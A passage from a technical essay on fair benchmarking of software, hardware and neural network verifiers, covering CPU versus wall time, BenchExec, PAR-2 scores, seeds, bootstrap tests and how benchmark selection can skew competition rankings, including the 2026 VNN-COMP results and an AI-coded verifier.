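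A framework's design can also make a good idea look bad, so a failure in one code base is weak evidence against an idea. When the same researchers first tried interpolation on software, they encoded the current position in the program as an ordinary variable, which didn't work in practice. CPV also encodes the position as a variable, yet ABC's interpolation solved about three-quarters of the tasks in its test. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since CPV packs many statements into each step and the test included only programs that CPV could translate.

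The CPV experiments also show how much a ranking can depend on the implementation. Chien and colleagues gave the same 1,167 tasks to several hardware checkers. IC3 and PDR are two names for the same basic method.

| Method and program | Relational encoding | Functional encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation in ABC | 868 | 866 |
| Interpolation in Pono | 781 | 800 |
| PDR in ABC | 696 | 794 |
| IC3 in rIC3 | 798 | 892 |

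Within ABC, interpolation solved more tasks than PDR under both encodings, so a careful researcher who used only ABC would have concluded that interpolation was the better method for these programs. But under the functional encoding, rIC3's version of IC3 solved more tasks than either version of interpolation. Under the relational encoding, it solved more than Pono's interpolation but fewer than ABC's. The two versions of IC3 differed by about 100 tasks under each encoding, which is more than interpolation's lead over PDR within ABC under the functional encoding.

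The comparison within ABC is still useful because it shows which of two existing engines works better on these circuits. To support a claim about the methods themselves, a researcher would need to find the same winner in at least one other framework or explain the difference with counts. For instance, a researcher could count how many solver calls ABC and rIC3 each make per proof. Similar counts would suggest that rIC3's code is faster, while a large difference would suggest that the two programs carry out the method differently.

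## Measuring time, memory and unfinished runs

Counts of subproblems or solver calls help explain why one verifier beats another, but users care about running time, so a comparison needs reliable times too. The ranking by time can depend on what the timer includes, what else the computer is doing, and how the researcher counts runs that never finish.

### CPU time and wall-clock time

*Wall-clock time*, or wall time, is the time from the start of a run to its end. *CPU time* is the total time that processor cores spend working on the run. A verifier that keeps four cores busy for 10 seconds uses 10 seconds of wall time and 40 seconds of CPU time. A verifier that runs on one core for 10 seconds but spends half that time waiting for a disk uses only 5 seconds of CPU time.

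Ranking methods by wall time instead of CPU time can reverse their order. In the 2018 comparison inside CPAchecker, k-induction used more CPU time per solved task than predicate abstraction but less wall time, because it did part of its work in parallel. An engineer waiting for an answer would prefer k-induction, while someone paying for processor time might prefer predicate abstraction. Reporting both measures takes almost no effort.

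CPU time is usually a better measure than wall time of how much computation a method needs, because it doesn't include waiting. But it also leaves out work done on a graphics processor, so comparisons of verifiers that use one have to rely on wall time.

### Child processes and memory limits

Many verifiers start other programs, such as SAT solvers, as *child processes*. Linux adds a child's CPU time to its parent's only if the child has ended and the parent has waited for it. Suppose a verifier uses 5 seconds of CPU time and its solver uses 95. If the verifier gets its answer, kills the solver and exits without waiting for it, the standard `time` command reports 5 seconds of CPU time instead of 100.

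This happened in SV-COMP 2013, that year's round of the annual software verification competition. Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2017) report in *Reliable benchmarking* that the first CPU times for one verifier, which combined several analyses, were far too low. The organisers noticed only by chance and had to rerun the verifier after a patch made it wait for its child processes.

The `ulimit` command limits memory for each process separately, so a verifier that runs five processes under a 4 GB limit could use 20 GB.

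Every run needs a memory limit, because otherwise it can use whatever memory is free on the machine at the time. Both the limit and the reported figure should refer to peak memory, the smallest amount with which the run would have succeeded. The size of a program's address space overstates peak memory, because programs reserve memory they never use. Checking memory use every second or so can miss a short peak. A limit of 15 GB is 15 billion bytes, so a researcher who sets it to 15 × 2^30 bytes allows 7.4% more memory than stated.

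### Runs that disturb each other

A large comparison can involve hundreds of thousands of runs, so researchers often do several at once on the same computer. To measure how much this distorts CPU time, Beyer and colleagues ran CPAchecker on a computer with two eight-core processors and added up the CPU time for the 2,414 programs it solved.

| Change in the set-up | CPU time before | CPU time after | Increase |
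|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs share a physical core instead of having one each | 16 h | 25 h | 53% |
| Eight runs on one processor instead of one | 16 h | 20 h | 22% |
| The same, with automatic clock boosting on | 13 h | 18 h | 39% |
| Eight runs on each of two processors instead of on one | 20 h | 22 h | 14% |
| Each run uses memory attached to the other processor | 23 h | 24 h | 6.8% |

(The hours are rounded, but the percentages come from the exact times.)

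The first increase is because a physical core can appear to the operating system as two virtual cores that share the same hardware. The next two come mainly from competition for cache and memory access. Clock boosting adds to the slowdown, because a processor runs faster when most of its cores are idle. Beyer and colleagues could not explain the slowdown from using both processors, which did not appear on two other machines.

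These figures apply to one verifier on one machine, but errors of this size could easily create or hide a 20% speedup. Such errors matter less for the number of instances solved, which rose only slightly when rIC3 used a much faster solver. Giving every verifier the same number of parallel runs helps, but crowding a computer still penalises verifiers that use a lot of memory. When Beyer and colleagues replaced CPAchecker with a calculator program that uses very little memory, running it on both processors caused no slowdown.

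Runs can also interfere with each other through software. *Reliable Benchmarking* (Wendler, Beyer and Löwe, 2026) shows part of an SV-COMP verifier's start script that cleans up by killing every running copy of the solvers Z3, MiniSat and Yices, including any that belong to other runs. Another tool took 10 seconds longer to start on some machines because of files left over from earlier runs, and its developers didn't know.

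BenchExec, a free program by the same group, prevents most of these problems. It uses a Linux feature called *control groups*, which keeps a verifier and all its child processes in one group that they can't leave. Linux then measures and limits the group as a whole, and BenchExec can stop every process in it at once. BenchExec also puts each run in a container that has its own temporary files, no network access and no view of other processes. The organisers of SV-COMP and the SAT competition use BenchExec. Beyer and colleagues found that none of the rival tools they examined in 2017 met all the requirements they had written themselves, but the weaknesses they describe follow from how Linux works and are easy to check.

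This command measures a single run:

`runexec --timelimit 900s --memlimit 15GB --cores 0-3 --memoryNodes 0 -- ./verifier program.c`

It limits the verifier to 900 seconds, four cores and 15 GB of memory, all of it attached to the first processor. Linux numbers cores differently on different machines, so cores 0 to 3 might be four physical cores or only two. The companion program `benchexec` runs a whole set of instances and chooses the cores itself.

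A reasonable procedure for a full comparison is:

1. Use identical machines, and record the processor model, memory, operating system and the version of every program.
2. Turn off clock boosting and swapping (moving data from memory to disk).
3. Give each run its own physical cores and the memory nearest to them. Use as few parallel runs as the schedule allows.
4. Set limits on CPU time, wall time and memory that cover all child processes.
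5. Start each run in a fresh container.
6. Mix the verifiers' runs together, so that a problem with the machine one afternoon doesn't affect only one of them.
7. Publish the result of every run, including failures.

Researchers can't always follow the second step. Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2021) note in *Complications for Computational Experiments from Modern Processors* that many experiments run on clusters to which the researcher has only limited access. Processors also keep changing. Some now contain up to three kinds of core, so the same program can run at different speeds on the same chip.

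### SV-COMP 2026 as a standard

Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, describe a large competition that applies these rules. It evaluated 74 verifiers, about 45 of them with active support from their developers, on 36,402 tasks in C and 1,731 in Java. The verifiers ran on a cluster of 168 machines with the same processor, an Intel Xeon E3-1230 v5, and BenchExec measured every run. Each run could use up to 15 minutes of CPU time, 15 GB of memory and four of a machine's eight virtual cores.

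Because the limit is on CPU time, a verifier that keeps all four cores busy has to finish within 3 minutes and 45 seconds of wall time. Parallel computing therefore gives no advantage. A limit of 15 minutes of wall time would have given the same verifier four times as much computation.

Time has little direct effect on the ranking. Total CPU time on the tasks that earned points is used only to break ties. A correct proof earns two points and a correctly reported violation earns one, whether it takes a second or 14 minutes. Wrong answers lose 16 or 32 points, and in most categories a separate program has to confirm the evidence for an answer.

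The organisers also normalise scores so that large categories don't dominate. They divide the score in each category by its number of tasks, add up the results and multiply by the average category size. Suppose one category has 1,000 tasks and another has 100. Verifier X scores 1,000 and 50 points, and verifier Y scores 900 and 100. X has the higher unnormalised total, 1,050 against 1,000. After normalisation, X has (1 + 0.5) × 550 = 825 points and Y has (0.9 + 1) × 550 = 1,045, so Y ranks higher.

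The machines and verifier limits were the same as in 2025, but there were more C tasks, up from 33,353. The organisers also added a ranking based only on answers that a program is correct, and 254 trial tasks in a new format called SV-LIB. They cut the CPU time limit for checking the evidence behind a proof from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage evidence that is much easier to check than the original task. An unchanged verifier could lose points under the new limit, so its scores in the two years aren't directly comparable.

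### Summarising runs that did not finish

If a researcher stops a run after 300 seconds, it might have needed one more second or another year to finish. No average can recover the remaining time, so every summary of a comparison makes some assumption about unfinished runs.

Suppose two verifiers attempt 100 instances. A solves 60 of them in 1 second each, and B solves 70 in 200 seconds each. Neither would solve any of the rest, however long it ran. With a limit of 300 seconds, their PAR-2 scores, which count each unsolved instance as twice the limit, are:

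A: (60 × 1 + 40 × 600) / 100 = 240.6 s

B: (70 × 200 + 30 × 600) / 100 = 320 s

| Time limit | Solved by A | Solved by B | PAR-2 of A | PAR-2 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 60 | 0 | 80.6 s | 200 s |
| 300 s | 60 | 70 | 240.6 s | 320 s |
| 1,000 s | 60 | 70 | 800.6 s | 740 s |

With a time limit of 100 seconds, A solves more instances and has the better PAR-2 score. At 300 seconds, B solves more instances, but A still has the better PAR-2 score. B's PAR-2 score becomes better than A's at a limit of about 697 seconds, although neither verifier behaves differently at that point. At 1,000 seconds, B is better on both measures.

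The penalty for unsolved instances matters as much as the time limit. Some competitions use PAR-10, which counts an unsolved instance as ten times the limit. With a 300-second limit, A scores 1,200.6 and B scores 1,040, so B wins. The right penalty depends on the user. Someone who checks thousands of small designs a day may prefer A, while someone who needs a proof of one particular chip will care mostly about the ten extra instances that B solves.

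The number of instances solved doesn't show that A is 200 times faster when it succeeds. The average time over solved instances does, but it favors a tool that fails on hard instances over one that solves them slowly. If A improved and solved ten more instances in 250 seconds each, its average would rise from 1 second to 36.6, making it look much slower. Its PAR-2 score would fall from 240.6 to 205.6, correctly showing an improvement.

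A *cactus plot* shows how many instances each verifier solves within any time limit up to the experiment's, rather than within a single chosen limit. It sorts each verifier's solved instances from fastest to slowest and plots the time for each against the number solved so far. In the example, A's line is flat at 1 second and ends at 60 instances, while B's is flat at 200 seconds and ends at 70.

The cactus plot doesn't show which instances each verifier solved. B might have solved all of A's 60 and ten others, or the two might have only 30 solved instances in common and together solve all 100. The plot looks the same in both cases. A *scatter plot* shows the difference, with one point for each instance, A's time on one axis and B's on the other, but it can compare only two verifiers at a time.

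The *virtual best solver* is a hypothetical program that runs the best real verifier for each instance. It measures how well the verifiers complement each other. If B solves every instance that A solves, the virtual best solver solves 70 instances and has a PAR-2 score of 200.6 at the 300-second limit. If A and B have only 30 solved instances in common, it solves all 100 and scores 80.6. A verifier that does worse on every overall measure may still be valuable because it solves instances that no other can.

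Nobody can run the virtual best solver, because that would require knowing in advance which solver is best for each instance. Its results also make differences due to luck look like differences in skill. If ten copies of one randomised solver each have an even chance of solving any given instance in time, each copy solves about half of the instances, but about 99.9% of instances are solved by at least one copy. The virtual best solver therefore seems to show that the copies have very different strengths.

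This probably happened to a lesser degree in a contest for programs that choose a solver for each instance. According to *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018), the virtual best solver on one set of random SAT formulas was 12 times faster than the best single solver. But most entrants did no better than that single solver. Most of the best solvers for this set were highly randomised, and the organisers had timed each only once per formula, so part of the 12-fold advantage was probably luck.

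### Seeds, repeated runs and statistical tests

Many solvers make some choices at random, for example to break ties between variables. A number called the *seed* determines these choices. Hurley and O'Sullivan (2015) found in *Statistical Regimes and Runtime Prediction* that the runtimes of repeated runs of the same solver often differ by several orders of magnitude, and that the top three solvers of the 2014 SAT Competition could have finished in any order.

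The random seed decided the winner of the 2017 algorithm selection contest. The winning program, ASAP.v2, did especially well on one problem set. When the organisers later ran it on that set with 1,500 different seeds, only about 0.5% of the seeds gave a result as good. ASAP.v2 would have finished third with its median score on that set. The organisers had judged each entrant on a single split of the data, whereas the 2015 contest had used ten.

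Even a program that makes no random choices can vary between runs. Some languages compile a program while it runs, and Marr (2026) notes in *pitfalls of benchmarking on modern systems* that this compilation can happen in the background with slightly different timing each time. He recommends either reporting the spread over many runs or controlling the causes of variation, for instance by fixing the processor's clock speed.

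*On Symmetry and Quantification* (2021) tests four verifiers on 29 protocols, running each tool ten times per protocol with different seeds. It reports the number of successful runs, the average time and the standard deviation. On a leader-election protocol, the paper's own tool, IC3PO, averaged 3 seconds and UPDR averaged 10. The standard deviation was 1 second or less for both, so the choice of seed doesn't explain the gap.

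A small lead in instances solved needs more caution because it can arise by chance. Suppose that 40 of 100 instances are close enough to the limit that a verifier has an even chance of solving each. Its total then has a standard deviation of about 3, and the difference between two equally good verifiers has one of about 4.5, so a lead of five instances from single runs is weak evidence that one verifier is better. Averaging ten runs of each verifier with different seeds would reduce that 4.5 to 1.4. If a verifier has no seed setting, shuffling the order of variables and clauses, as Katebi and colleagues did for MiniSAT, has a similar effect. Repeated runs can take a lot of CPU time, though. A verifier that timed out on every C task in SV-COMP 2026 would use 379 days in a single pass.

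Repeating runs on one machine can't show whether another machine would give a different ranking. In *Truth in advertising*, Hazelhurst (2010) compared Clustal and MUSCLE, two programs for aligning biological sequences. Clustal was 2.34 times faster than MUSCLE on one computer but 15% slower on another with a different compiler. He also timed a single program on more than 40 computers, and it took 96 seconds on a 2.33 GHz Xeon but 362 seconds on an older 2.4 GHz Xeon. A researcher who copied a rival's time from a paper and adjusted it for clock speed could be wrong by almost a factor of four.

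Statistical tests can estimate how much a ranking depends on the particular instances in a benchmark. Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023), in *Competitions in AI*, use the *bootstrap*. From a competition with 500 instances, they draw 500 at random, allowing repeats, so some instances are left out. They recalculate the ranking and repeat the process 10,000 times. They treat two solvers as tied unless one beats the other in more than 95% of these samples, and they require a higher percentage when they test many solvers at once.

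In the main track of the 2016 SAT Competition, the official winner came first in only 38% of bootstrap samples. Seventeen of the 29 solvers tied for first place. For 36 of the 500 instances, removing that instance alone changed the order of the top three. A track with 5,000 instances produced a single clear winner. The bootstrap reuses the recorded times, so it isn't a substitute for repeating the runs with new seeds.

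For two verifiers, a simpler test uses only the instances that exactly one of them solved. In the example with a 300-second limit, suppose B solved all of A's instances and ten more. If each of those ten had been equally likely to favour A or B, a split as uneven as ten to none would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so B's lead is probably not luck. Suppose instead that both solved 30 instances, B alone solved another 40 and A alone another 30. A split at least that uneven would then occur about 28% of the time, so B's lead is only weak evidence that it would solve more on a fresh set of similar instances. The totals are 60 and 70 in both cases, so readers can't run the test if a paper reports only totals.

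## How neural network verifiers work and where their speed comes from

α,β-CROWN has led neural network verification for years. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, list it as the winner of the yearly competition from 2021 to 2025, and it won again in 2026. Its developers combined tighter bounds, quicker ways of computing them, and graphics processors (GPUs) that handle thousands of subproblems together. These changes arrived within a few years of each other, which makes it hard to say how much of the speed came from each.

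### One run from start to finish

A verifier usually starts by searching for a counterexample, then computes bounds on the output for the whole input region. If neither step settles the instance, it begins branch and bound, handling a large batch of subproblems at once.

The usual search method is *projected gradient descent*. It starts from an allowed input, works out which small change would move the output towards a violation, and takes a step in that direction. If the step leaves the allowed region, the search moves the input back to the edge. For example, the network used earlier computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) for x in [-1, 1], and the property to check is that y is at most 0.9. At x = 0.3, y increases with x, so steps of 0.25 take the search to 0.55, 0.8 and 1.05. The search then moves 1.05 back to 1, which is a counterexample because y is 1 there.

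SuperSimple, the 2026 entrant that never splits, shows how much the search and the first bounds can do alone. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 violations in the competition's regular track, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties against 1,982. Most of the violations that α,β-CROWN can find are therefore easy to find, and its extra machinery helps mainly with proofs.

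The choice of instances partly explains the gap in proofs. For a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team removed every instance that basic bound propagation could prove. On this benchmark, SuperSimple found all 33 violations that α,β-CROWN found but proved none of the 127 properties. SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a GPU, so some of its attempts may have failed because they ran out of time rather than because its bounds were too loose.

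### Two straight lines in place of a ReLU

Suppose a verifier knows that the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is already linear. The difficult case is when l is negative and u is positive. The verifier then encloses the ReLU between two straight lines, which is called a *linear relaxation*:

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l), for any a between 0 and 1

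The upper line connects the ReLU's values at the two ends, 0 at z = l and u at z = u, and the ReLU stays below it in between. The lower line is valid because a·z is at most z when z is positive, and at most 0 when z is negative.

In the small network, both units have inputs between -1 and 1, so the upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(-x) ≤ (1 - x)/2

Adding them cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. This proves the earlier property, that y is at most 1.5, without a split. Interval arithmetic needed a split because it dropped the link between the two units, whereas the lines keep x in the formula until the end.

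CROWN, a 2018 method, does this for deep networks. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each unit with one of its lines until only the network's inputs remain. It needs l and u for every hidden unit first, so it runs the same calculation for each layer in turn. Loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next, because a wider range puts the upper line further above the ReLU. At z = 0, the gap is -ul/(u - l), which is 0.5 when the range is [-1, 1] and 5 when it is [-10, 10].

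The slope a of the lower line can be chosen, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. For example, y = ReLU(x) - 0.5x on [-1, 1] equals |x|/2, so it is never below 0. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line ax gives (a - 0.5)x, whose minimum over the range is -|a - 0.5|. This lower bound on y is -0.5 when a is 0 or 1, and exactly 0 when a is 0.5.

CROWN chooses slopes by a simple rule. α-CROWN starts from slopes chosen this way and improves them by gradient steps. In this example, two steps of 0.25 from a = 1 raise the bound from -0.5 to -0.25 and then to 0. Each step takes another pass through the network, so tightening the bounds leaves less time for splits.

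### Splitting on a GPU

When a verifier splits on a ReLU, each subproblem assumes a sign for the ReLU's input, z. This assumption also rules out some inputs to the network, but ordinary bound propagation doesn't take this into account.

Suppose z = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs in [-1, 1], and the output is ReLU(z) + x₁. Where z ≥ 0, the output equals 2x₁ + x₂. Over the whole square, that expression has a minimum of -3 at x₁ = x₂ = -1, but z = -2 there, so the point is outside the z ≥ 0 subproblem.

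β-CROWN, which its developers published in 2021, corrects for this by subtracting β·z from the expression, where β is any number that isn't negative. Since z ≥ 0 throughout the subproblem, the subtraction can only lower the value there, and the minimum over the square is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the expression becomes

2x₁ + x₂ - (x₁ + x₂) = x₁

Its minimum is -1, the true minimum for this subproblem. The verifier adjusts β by gradient steps, as it adjusts the slopes.

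Bound propagation runs well on a GPU because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications. All the subproblems use the same network weights, so the verifier can stack them and process them together in a few large multiplications. The alternative is to give each subproblem, with its constraints, to a linear programming solver, which suits a GPU poorly because it takes many steps that depend on each other.

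Suppose each GPU call takes 1 millisecond plus 0.001 milliseconds per subproblem. Processing 10,000 subproblems one at a time would take about 10 seconds, but only 11 milliseconds in a single batch. However, the search tree has to grow before it can fill a batch. After five rounds of splitting each subproblem in two, there are at most 32, so batching helps most on instances that need many splits. GPU memory also limits batch size, and Agate, another 2026 entrant, had to use smaller batches for large networks.

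### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks became a standard test through Reluplex, a verifier that Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programming. It treats the output of each ReLU as a separate variable, lets that variable temporarily have the wrong value for the ReLU's input, and then tries to correct it. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive, only if the corrections keep failing.

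On the small network, Reluplex would look for a violation of y ≤ 1.5 by treating the two units' outputs as free variables p and q, each between 0 and 1, with p + q ≥ 1.5. It might begin with x = 0, p = 1 and q = 0.5. Both outputs are wrong, since ReLU(0) is 0. Raising x to 1 makes p correct but q should then be 0, while lowering x to -0.5 makes q correct but p should then be 0. After several failures, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. If x ≥ 0, then q = 0 and p is at most 1, so the sum can't reach 1.5. The same argument works for x ≤ 0, so the property holds.

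Researchers also translated networks into mixed-integer programs, which let them use commercial solvers with decades of work behind them. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake published a well-known version in 2019. The encoding describes p = ReLU(z) with a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ z, p ≤ u·d, p ≤ z - l(1 - d)

These conditions force p = z if d = 1 and p = 0 if d = 0. A solver usually begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. The largest possible p is then u(z - l)/(u - l), which is the upper line of the linear relaxation. So the two approaches start from the same approximation, and both benefit from tight values of l and u. α,β-CROWN still uses this encoding for some smaller networks, after computing l and u with α-CROWN.

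α-CROWN's main advantage over a linear programming solver is therefore speed rather than tightness. In the example ReLU(x) - 0.5x, a solver given only the constraints p ≥ 0 and p ≥ x would find the same lower bound of 0 that α-CROWN finds with a = 0.5. In general, with the same l and u for every hidden unit, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. α-CROWN can get a slightly tighter bound by also adjusting the slopes it uses to compute l and u.

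Later versions of α,β-CROWN added *cutting planes*, which are extra linear conditions that every real input satisfies but some points allowed by the relaxation do not. In the original small network, x and -x can't both be positive, so the 0-or-1 variables for its two units satisfy d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1. BICCOS, a method from 2024, derives such conditions from branches that the verifier has already settled. If the verifier has shown that no violation is possible when two units are both on, it can exclude that combination everywhere else in the tree. This closely resembles clause learning in SAT solvers, which NeuralSAT, the fourth-place verifier in 2026, uses directly.

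### What made ACAS Xu faster

Some early ACAS Xu runs took days, while the time limit in 2026 was 116 seconds. The 186 instances cover four properties checked on all 45 networks and six more checked on one network each. The property holds in 139 instances and fails in 47. The 2026 entrants combined bounds, splitting and hardware in different ways, so their results give some idea of which combination is needed.

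| Verifier | Bounds | Splits? | GPU? | Properties proven, out of 139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | CROWN, then α-CROWN | No | No | 54 |
| Agate | Interval arithmetic | Yes, on inputs | Yes | 85 |
| nnenum | Several levels, up to exact sets | Yes | No | 139 |
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with optimised slopes | Yes | Yes | 139 |

Tight bounds without splitting proved 54 properties, and the loosest bounds with splitting and a GPU proved 85. nnenum proved all 139 on an ordinary processor, so a GPU isn't necessary for this benchmark. (nnenum propagates exact or approximate sets of values through the network, and splits a set where a ReLU changes from off to on.)

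nnenum's machine had 64 virtual cores, though, which is a lot of parallel hardware. If a proof originally took one day and now takes at most 116 seconds, it has become at least 745 times faster. Suppose that the original run used one core and that nnenum made perfect use of all 64. Parallel computing would then explain a factor of 64 and leave a factor of at least 12 for better methods, better code and faster cores. Real programs rarely use 64 cores perfectly, so the remaining factor is probably larger.

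ACAS Xu is a poor guide to larger networks, because it has only five inputs and 300 ReLUs. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which nnenum didn't enter, each network has 3,072 inputs and millions of weights. α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties there, while Bright proved 89 on the same type of GPU machine. Bright, which a team at the University of Kent is still developing, uses the bound propagation of α-CROWN and β-CROWN. The gap is hard to explain, because it could come from cutting planes, better choices of which unit to split, or more mature code.

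Comparing older verifiers with newer ones raises the same problem. Before 2021, many complete verifiers called a linear programming solver on a CPU for each subproblem. α-CROWN, introduced in a paper whose title mentions "rapid and massively parallel incomplete verifiers", changed both the method of computing bounds and the hardware. A speed comparison between α-CROWN and the older verifiers therefore measures the combined effect of both changes.

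Measuring the effects of batching and the GPU separately would not take much work. A researcher could run α,β-CROWN on one GPU, first with batches of one subproblem and then with batches of 10,000. For properties that hold, the number of subproblems should barely change, so the difference in time would be the effect of batching. Another run on a CPU would show how much the GPU contributes.

### Tighter bounds or more subproblems per second

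Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to α,β-CROWN, does allow a comparison inside a single program. It uses the linear bounds to rule out parts of the input region. Suppose bound propagation on the square [-1, 1] × [-1, 1] shows that a violation is possible only where x₁ + x₂ < -1. Since x₂ is at least -1, x₁ must be below 0, and likewise for x₂. The verifier can shrink the square to [-1, 0] × [-1, 0], a quarter of the original area, and compute tighter bounds there.

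PaperNotes' *Clip-and-Verify*, an online summary of the method, describes two versions. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the region with a simple formula, as in this example. *Complete clipping* also uses the condition itself when it computes bounds for hidden units, which takes an iterative calculation. A unit whose input is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 is still undecided on the smaller square, where its input ranges from -1.5 to 0.5. With the condition x₁ + x₂ < -1, the input is below -0.5, so the unit is always off and the verifier never has to split on it.

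Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists times and subproblem counts for α,β-CROWN with and without clipping. Its *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* covers networks that control a simulated drone, and its *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* covers networks for databases and video streaming. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Time | Relative time per subproblem |
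|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone control | None | 142.3 million | 115 s | 1 |
| Drone control | Relaxed | 92.4 million | 99 s | 1.3 |
| Drone control | Complete | 5.3 million | 84 s | 19.5 |
| Databases and video | None | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 1 |
| Databases and video | Relaxed | 2.7 million | 1,194 s | 1.2 |
| Databases and video | Complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 3.7 |

On the drone networks, complete clipping reduces the number of subproblems 27-fold, but each one takes almost 20 times as long, so the total time falls by only 27%. On the other benchmark, it halves the number of subproblems but increases the total time by 80%. Judged only by the number of subproblems, complete clipping would be the best version on both benchmarks.

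Relaxed clipping has a much smaller effect on the counts but saves time on both benchmarks. Its simple formula adds little work to each subproblem, while the iterative calculation in complete clipping adds a lot. That extra work could take relatively more or less time on a different chip, so a different version might be faster on the drone networks.

These figures need some caution because they are second-hand and the method's own developers ran the tests. PaperNotes does give the same maximum reduction in subproblems, 96%. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' claim that clipping can cut both problem size and running time by more than 50% on networks that certify the stability of a controller. The drone benchmark is of this kind, but the largest time saving Wizwand lists for it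 is 27%. The developers may have had different networks in mind.

All three versions proved the same properties, 40 on the drone networks and 194 on the others. Counting solved instances would therefore have shown no difference between them.

### A verifier that an AI system wrote in two months

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created vibecheck, the verifier that came second in 2026, over two months. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. They call vibecheck "vibe-coded", which usually means that a person describes what a program should do and an AI system writes most of the code.

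vibecheck combines known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and slopes optimised in the style of α-CROWN. Its developers describe its GPU-based branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". It used the same type of machine as α,β-CROWN, and the results were very close.

| Regular track, 2026 | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck |
|---|---|---|
| Properties proven | 1,982 | 1,947 |
| Violations found | 1,182 | 1,161 |
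| Total solved, out of 3,373 | 3,164 | 3,108 |

α,β-CROWN builds on research that began in 2018, and its 2026 team had nine people. Hooker objected in 1995 that polished code takes time a researcher could spend on experiments. If two people can get within 2% of the leading program in two months, that objection has lost much of its force, at least in this field. It also becomes harder for the author of a new method to argue that a fast implementation would take too much work.

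Two months understates what the work required, however. Bak wrote nnenum and has proposed several of the competition's benchmarks, and VNN-COMP lists him as a general chair for 2026. He knew which techniques work and what a good result looks like. A newcomer with the same agent might have spent the two months on a poor design. Ladner and colleagues don't report how many hours Wehbe and Bak worked or what they paid for the model.

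vibecheck's developers also had a great deal of public material. The code of α,β-CROWN is on GitHub, along with the competition's benchmarks and past results. An agent can run an old instance, compare its answer with the winner's, look for the slow part of its own program and try again. Few programming tasks come with so many worked examples, so this probably helped a lot.

But public material can't be the whole explanation, because every other team had it too. Bright reimplements several of the same techniques and solved 2,048 instances, though it supports fewer kinds of network. nnenum, which Wehbe and Bak also entered, solved 1,378, though they entered it in about half as many benchmarks and it doesn't use a GPU. vibecheck also did well on less familiar problems. Four of the six benchmarks in the competition's extended track specified their properties only in a format released in 2026.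 vibecheck scored 96% as many points as α,β-CROWN in that track, compared with 97% in the regular track. However, its developers could test on these benchmarks before submitting, so they weren't a blind test.

vibecheck did fall further behind on one new benchmark, which consists of image classifiers that are unusually hard to verify. It proved 22 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 27. A gap of five properties on 60 instances is weak evidence of anything, especially since the benchmark's author used α,β-CROWN's running times to select the instances.

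For comparing methods, vibecheck matters most as a possible second implementation. Een and colleagues' successful rewrite of IC3 showed that the method didn't depend on Bradley's code. If vibecheck's code is similarly independent, its result suggests that α,β-CROWN's lead over the other entrants comes mainly from published methods and a GPU, rather than from details that only its developers know. If the agent copied large parts of α,β-CROWN's code, the result is much weaker evidence about the methods. A cleaner experiment would give an agent the papers but no access to rival code, and test the resulting program on unpublished benchmarks.

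Even then, a close total wouldn't show that the two programs are equally fast. A large difference in speed may change the number of solved instances only slightly, as with the model checker rIC3 and its faster SAT solver. vibecheck could be several times slower than α,β-CROWN on hard instances and still come within 2% of its total.

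## Choosing test problems and limiting tuning

In 2026, the top two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, solved the same number of instances on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, so their order depended only on the other 11. The 13 tied benchmarks contain 2,105 of the 3,373 instances. A verifier's settings can matter as much as the choice of instances, because a team that knows the test problems can tune the verifier to them.

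### How selection changes a result

Suppose verifiers A and B attempt 1,000 instances. Both solve 500, only A solves 100, only B solves 150, and neither solves the other 250. B is slightly better, but the result changes a lot if a researcher keeps only some of the instances.

| Instances kept | Number | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 650 |
| Those A solved | 600 | 600 | 500 |
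| Those A failed to solve | 400 | 0 | 150 |
| Those exactly one verifier solved | 250 | 100 | 150 |

The situation in the second row can arise unintentionally. If A's developers publish the instances that A solved, and other researchers adopt them as a benchmark, every later verifier is tested on problems that suit A. The third row shows the opposite mistake. If someone tests a new tool on the problems where an old tool timed out, the new tool cannot do worse than the old one.

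In the last row, the researcher has dropped the instances that are too easy or too hard to distinguish the two methods. The methods are still ranked correctly, and the test takes much less computing time, but B's lead grows from 8% to 50%. A user with ordinary problems would see the 8% lead.

### Benchmarks from the winner's team

The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed 7 of the 24 regular benchmarks, going by the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. These 7 contain 30% of the instances. A team naturally proposes the kind of problems it works on, and its own verifier probably supports them well.

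Removing the seven benchmarks gives a rough idea of how much they affected the ranking. On each benchmark, the best verifier gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share.

| Verifier | Score on the team's 7 benchmarks | Score on the other 17 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 643.9 | 1,700.0 |
| vibecheck | 646.1 | 1,632.5 |
| PyRAT | 380.6 | 1,433.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 352.9 | 1,372.6 |

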